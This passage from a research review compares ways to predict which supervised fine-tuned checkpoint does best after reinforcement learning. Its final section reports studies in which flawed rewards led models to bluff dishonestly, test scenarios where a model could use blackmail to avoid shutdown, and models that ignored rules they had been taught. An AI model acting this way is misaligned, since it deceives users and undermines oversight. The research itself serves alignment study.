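They conclude that all three measure how close the model stayed to the original during training, not how ready it is for RL. Models trained with a KL penalty stayed closer to the original than models trained with plain SFT, but generally did no better after RL. PEAR changed the model more than plain SFT did, but usually led to better results.

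The puzzle scores mostly support this. The strongest KL penalty, which should keep the model closest to the original, led to the lowest final score. The lightest penalty led to a higher score than plain SFT, so a small penalty may help even though a larger one doesn't.

Another weakness of spectral drift is that it ignores changes in the directions, which mattered much more than changes in the strengths in Jin and colleagues' experiments. If a matrix's directions rotate while its strengths stay the same, its drift is zero.

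A more promising measurement compares the directions of the SFT and RL updates. Zhang and colleagues ran ten more steps of SFT and ten steps of GRPO from each SFT model, averaged the gradients for each, and calculated the angle between their leading directions. PEAR gave the smallest angle. Stronger KL penalties gave larger angles, although they kept the model closer to the original. The measurement requires only a little RL, but they don't report how well the angle predicts the final ranking across all the objectives.

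### Newer proposals

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Clarity*, look at whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They score each sampled answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For each answer, let a be its average distance from the other scores in its own group, correct or wrong, and b its average distance from the scores in the other group. Its silhouette value is

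(b − a) / max(a, b)

and a problem's clarity is the average over all its answers. Suppose two correct answers score 0.90 and 0.88 and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.74. Clarity is then 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. If the scores of the two groups overlap, it falls towards zero or below.

The idea is that RL should be easier when correct and wrong answers are already well separated. But the formula gives the same 0.82 if the model is more confident in the wrong answers. When Sun and colleagues use clarity to weight problems during RL, they correct for this by making the value negative whenever wrong answers have the higher average score. That weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.2% to 18.1%, so clarity may be useful during RL.

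Clarity has barely been tested as a predictor. Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.815 between clarity and accuracy, but they measured both at the same points during training, when both may rise simply because the model is improving. Most of their comparisons between Qwen and Llama models also use versions that had already been through RL. Clarity is undefined when the answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, so it leaves out exactly the problems GRPO can't learn from.

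Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested pass@k as a predictor on models that hadn't been through SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and ran RL directly on each checkpoint they saved during pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH.

This is an easier test than choosing between SFT models, because the later checkpoints had simply been trained on more text. Bansal and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. For some early checkpoints, RL worked with some seeds and failed with others, and no measurement of the starting model alone could predict that difference. They also found that a 4-billion-parameter model started with higher MATH accuracy than the smaller one but didn't gain more from RL, so a measurement that predicts the final score well may predict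 the improvement poorly.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied that improvement directly, one problem at a time. Duan collected eight post-training runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten that started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, nearly all released by other groups. Duan looked for a way to predict which problems a new run would learn to solve, considering only those that the starting model solved in at most about 10% of attempts.

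Duan first estimated how predictable the gains were. If the average gains from two halves of the runs have a correlation of r, then the reliability of the average over all the runs is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and no predictor should be expected to have a correlation above √R with that average. For example, r = 0.65 gives a reliability of 0.79 and a limit of 0.89. The actual limits were about 0.9 for both starting models, so separate runs largely agreed on which problems improved.

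The table shows the average correlation between each predictor and the gains in a new run.

| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| A larger model's accuracy on the problem | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best measurement of the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Part of the existing checkpoint's advantage comes from shared noise. Both sets of gains subtract the same estimate of the starting model's accuracy, so any error in that estimate makes the two sets look more alike. With separate estimates, the existing checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28 but were still the highest for both starting models.

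This method predicts which problems will improve, not which SFT model will be best after RL. Its results suggest that SFT can change which problems RL improves. DeepSeek made the first starting model by fine-tuning the second, yet across the problems both could sometimes solve, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. An RL run from one SFT model may therefore be a poor guide to a run from another, even if both came from the same pretrained model. Some of the difference may be due to the test settings, because Duan allowed the first model about ten times as many tokens per answer.

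### The predictors compared

| Predictor | Cost | Settings tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One pass over stored solutions | Number of examples and epochs, on two mathematics models | Can't compare models trained on different datasets |
| Pass@64 | 256 answers per question in the main tests | SFT data and epochs on two mathematics models; epochs on a coding model | Nearly equal for coding models with very different results |
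| Pass@128 and majority vote | At least 128 answers per question | SFT objectives on one puzzle model | Didn't preserve the order, though several scores look wrong |
| Pass@8 and response length | Several answers per question | Three checkpoints of a tool-using model | No numerical cut-off |
| Entropy before RL | One pass over the prompts | SFT length on two coding models | Missed a weak checkpoint and flagged a good one |
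| Entropy drop during RL | 150 steps of RL | SFT length on one coding model | Missed the same weak checkpoint |
| Distance from the original model | One pass over stored solutions, or a comparison of weights | SFT objectives on one puzzle model | PEAR changed the model more but usually did better |
| Distributional clarity | Many answers per question, with their probabilities | Three model families, mostly after RL | Undefined when all answers are right or all are wrong |
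| Pass@k without SFT | Up to 32 answers per question | Pretraining checkpoints | Can't predict failures that depend on the seed |
| Gains of an existing checkpoint | A finished RL run and dozens of answers per question | 18 runs from two starting models | Predicts which problems improve, not which SFT model wins |

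## How should SFT methods be compared when RL will follow?

The surest way to compare SFT methods when RL will follow is to run the same RL on each resulting model and compare the final scores. That takes too much compute when there are many candidates, so developers also need a way to narrow them down with less compute. Researchers have tested several parts of such a procedure, but apparently not the whole.

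### When the SFT score is enough

The post-SFT score is still the right measure for a model that will go straight to users. Scores from before RL are also a reasonable guide to skills that the planned RL won't improve. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, compares RL runs that started from a model with SFT alone and from one that had also had direct preference optimization (DPO). On tests that RL didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the DPO model was often ahead and stayed ahead throughout RL.

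The right measure also depends on which kind of training comes next. *From SFT to RL* (2026) studied models that look for security vulnerabilities in code. When preference optimization followed, stronger SFT models kept leading to better results. When GRPO followed, the model that started from five epochs of SFT scored 9.1% lower than the one that started from three, although skipping SFT was worse still. The best checkpoint for one kind of training can therefore be the wrong choice for another. SFT scores are still not a safe guide for preference training in general, since Zhu and colleagues found their largest reversal there. In their survey of RL operations, Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose the starting model together with the task and the type of feedback.

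### What to report about a new SFT objective

Researchers who propose an SFT objective should state whether the resulting model is meant for direct use or as a starting point for RL. If it is a starting point, a post-SFT score isn't enough. The table lists what else to report and whether the advice rests on experiments or inference.

| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after the same RL | The order can change | Experiments by many groups |
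| Results on at least two model families | SFT length reversed the order on Qwen but not on DeepSeek | Experiments, including those of Aphale and Liu |
| Every result from at least three RL runs per model | A single run can be lucky | Mostly inference, since few groups repeated RL |
| Rank correlation with an interval, and the points lost by choosing the SFT leader | A correlation from a few models is very uncertain | Inference from statistics |
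| The whole RL curve | The peak and the final score can favour different models | Experiments on one coding model |

Running RL with identical problems and settings shows which model is the best starting point for one fixed recipe. A developer who can adapt the recipe may care more about how each model does with RL suited to it. *Olmo 3*, for example, filtered the RL problems separately for each starting model, which avoids giving one of them problems that are too easy or too hard. A paper could report the runs with identical problems and settings as its main result and add runs tuned to each model.

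Three runs per model are a compromise. If scores from repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for the difference between two single runs is about 5.5 points. Averaging three runs of each model reduces it to about 3.2.

To get a rough 95% interval for a rank correlation ρ between m models, convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

then add and subtract 1.96 × √(1.06 / (m − 3)), and convert both ends back. For the seven objectives on the larger puzzle model, whose correlation was 0.52, the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.92. Even with 30 models, a correlation of 0.7 has an interval from 0.45 to 0.85. With three models the formula gives no interval at all.

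Most papers compare only a handful of objectives, so the correlation between SFT and post-RL scores will rarely be conclusive. The number of points lost by choosing the model with the highest SFT score is easier to interpret. If that model scores 55% after RL and the best model scores 63%, the loss is 8 points.

The full curve matters because a run can fail despite a high peak. On the Qwen model that Aphale and Liu trained, RL performance peaked at step 250 after one epoch of SFT and at step 50 after 5.8 epochs. The checkpoint with the highest peak also did not have the best score after RL.

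### Choosing a checkpoint in stages

Suppose a developer has eight SFT checkpoints and plans 400 steps of RL. A staged selection could go as follows:

1. Screen all eight without RL. Discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, rank the rest by pass@64, and keep four.
2. Run the first 150 steps of the planned RL on those four. Use the settings of the full run, including its learning-rate schedule, so that the pilots can continue.
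3. Continue two of the pilots to 400 steps and keep the model with the better final score.

Kang and colleagues recommend the screen, but its measurements are poorly tested on models trained with different SFT objectives. A developer comparing objectives could therefore skip it and run a pilot on all eight.

| Plan | RL steps |
|---|---|
| All eight in full: 8 × 400 | 3,200 |
| Four pilots, two continued: 4 × 150 + 2 × 250 | 1,100 |
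| Eight pilots, two continued: 8 × 150 + 2 × 250 | 1,700 |
| Four pilots, two continued, then two more full runs of each finalist: 1,100 + 4 × 400 | 2,700 |

The basic plan needs about two-thirds less RL training than running all eight checkpoints once. It still needs less with three complete runs of each finalist.

These figures leave out the compute used for screening. The recipe in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* generates 8 or 16 answers to each of 128 problems per RL step, or 1,024 to 2,048 answers. Kang and colleagues' pass@64 estimate takes 128,000 answers per checkpoint on MATH-500 alone. Screening eight checkpoints this way takes as many answers as 500 to 1,000 RL steps, which could cancel much of the compute saved. With 64 answers to each of 200 problems, the figure falls to 50 to 100 steps, but the ranking is noisier. In both cases, screening uses somewhat less compute than that many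 RL steps because it involves no weight updates.

The 150-step mark comes from Aphale and Liu's two-stage test. Their reversal was already visible at step 50, so keeping two pilots instead of one would probably have included both the model with the highest peak and the one with the highest score after RL.

### Can a short pilot pick the wrong model?

A pilot run can lead to choosing the wrong model if the learning curves cross after it ends. Suppose one model trails another by 4 points at step 150 but gains 2 points more every 100 steps. If both keep that pace, they are level at step 350, and the model that trailed is 1 point ahead at step 400.

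This is the risk behind Kang and colleagues' warning about early stopping. But the paper they cite for it, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, is evidence only against ranking pilot runs by how much they improve. Its strongest SFT model on the 2024 AIME gained less from RL but still finished first, so ranking pilot runs by score might have worked.

The same paper has better evidence against short pilots. Accuracy fell for roughly the first 600 steps of its first RL stage, which had an 8,000-token limit, so a 150-step pilot would have ended during that fall. The score at the end of that stage was also a poor predictor of the score after the next one. The Nvidia team tried stopping the first stage after 1,200, 1,600 and 2,300 steps, and the models scored 44.6%, 46.5% and 46.8% on the 2025 AIME. After the second stage, they scored 56.7%, 56.7% and 54.8%, so the model with the longest first stage went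 from the highest score to the lowest. The differences are small, and the paper treats the three results as comparable, but the extra progress in the first stage didn't carry over. When a recipe changes the length limit or the problems partway through, a pilot should run past the first change.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) shows that the rate of improvement early in RL can identify the best final model even when the early reward does not. It trained agents to navigate software screens, starting RL after one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model began with a lower reward, but it learned faster and settled at the highest level.

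So neither the score nor the rate of improvement is reliable on its own. One sensible approach is to continue the pilot with the highest score and the one improving fastest, rather than the top two by score. This suggestion is inferred from a few cases, and it could fail if the best model leads on neither measure.

### How developers have chosen

Technical reports seldom explain how developers chose the starting point for RL. *Olmo 3* does, though it compares training stages rather than SFT checkpoints. The developers ran the final RL mix from both the SFT model and the DPO model, and chose the DPO model because the SFT model never scored higher after RL. The evidence favours this kind of comparison, which is decided by the final scores. The two models scored about the same on Omega, a mathematics test that RL directly targeted. The SFT model nearly caught up on the 2025 AIME, where the DPO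 model had little room to improve. More SFT on the preferred responses from the DPO data could not replace DPO, since it lowered every score.

Nvidia relied more on the SFT score for *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. The team trained on each dataset until accuracy levelled off, which took five or six epochs on the two largest. The team suggests that some overfitting helps with long solutions, probably because a model in use has to continue from its own imperfect text. It ran RL on models trained on different datasets but doesn't report RL from earlier epochs of the same run, so its results support its choice of dataset better than its choice of when to stop SFT.

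Cheng and colleagues came closer to fully testing their choice of stopping point, because they also ran RL from an earlier checkpoint and a later one. Their final 30-billion-parameter tool-using model scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME.

### Does safety training survive RL?

RL can also change behaviour that accuracy benchmarks don't measure, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested honesty by fine-tuning models to judge whether a program was correct and, if it wasn't, to give a counterexample, an input on which it fails. They then ran GRPO with a deliberately flawed reward. The model received b whenever it called a program correct, whether or not it was, and r for a counterexample that worked.

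On a buggy program, calling it correct is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, the attempt earns pr on average. Under GRPO, honesty should therefore survive roughly when

pr / b > 1

One of the fine-tuned code models had a p of 0.735. With r set to 1, the reward for an unchecked "correct" would have to stay below 0.735.

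Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and mathematics questions that the model could decline to answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. In six of the conditions, they found a lower ratio at which honesty collapsed in every run. The rule isn't exact, because honesty can survive at a ratio slightly below 1 if the model gets better at honest attempts quickly enough.

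This means two SFT models could be equally honest before RL but very different after it. In one logic task, extra training raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At one reward setting, honesty survived in all three runs from the improved model and in none of the three from the original. The extra training was itself RL, but SFT that raised p might have a similar effect. Developers comparing SFT models could therefore measure both how often a model makes honest attempts and how often those attempts succeed.

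In four runs just below the threshold, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, so anyone who stopped a pilot at the low point would have rejected a model that was going to recover. When the ratio was 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, which a test using only buggy programs would not have shown.

RL with ordinary rewards may do little damage. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that RL with automatically checked answers changed scores on existing alignment measures by 1.53 points on average, much less than SFT did. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reported that such RL maintained or improved safety on five adversarial benchmarks.

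But an average can hide large losses in particular models. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (*Safety Mid-Training*, 2026) ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B with either a mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts and their rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary base model, but by only 1.4 points for a model that had first learned to reason about safety in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

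When the model learned about safety seemed to matter. Before RL, using the same reasoning examples for SFT left the attack success rate at 22.8%, while using them for mid-training brought it down to 7.5%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar result, although it tested later fine-tuning rather than RL. Behaviour taught by alignment SFT alone survived less well than behaviour taught through mid-training or with some of the model's own responses mixed in.

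In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tracked safety behaviour through RL in a version of the company's own training. They compared four versions of a small Claude model. The baseline had generic SFT. The other three first learned from synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave, and two of those then had SFT on carefully written responses about harmlessness or the model's values. They tested all four throughout RL, including in fictional scenarios where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The advantage over the baseline from the documents and the better SFT lasted through RL. But the RL rewarded harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would survive RL aimed only at mathematics or coding.

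RL can also erase such differences. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mid-trained versions of a Gemma 4 model in different ways, teaching one of them a charter of rules. After SFT, the versions behaved very differently. After RL without written reasoning, they behaved similarly, choosing profit slightly more than half the time, and the charter-trained version differed from the control by only 8%. When RL allowed written reasoning, the charter-trained model often reasoned about the rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then made the profitable choice anyway. Asking a model about its rules after RL is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.
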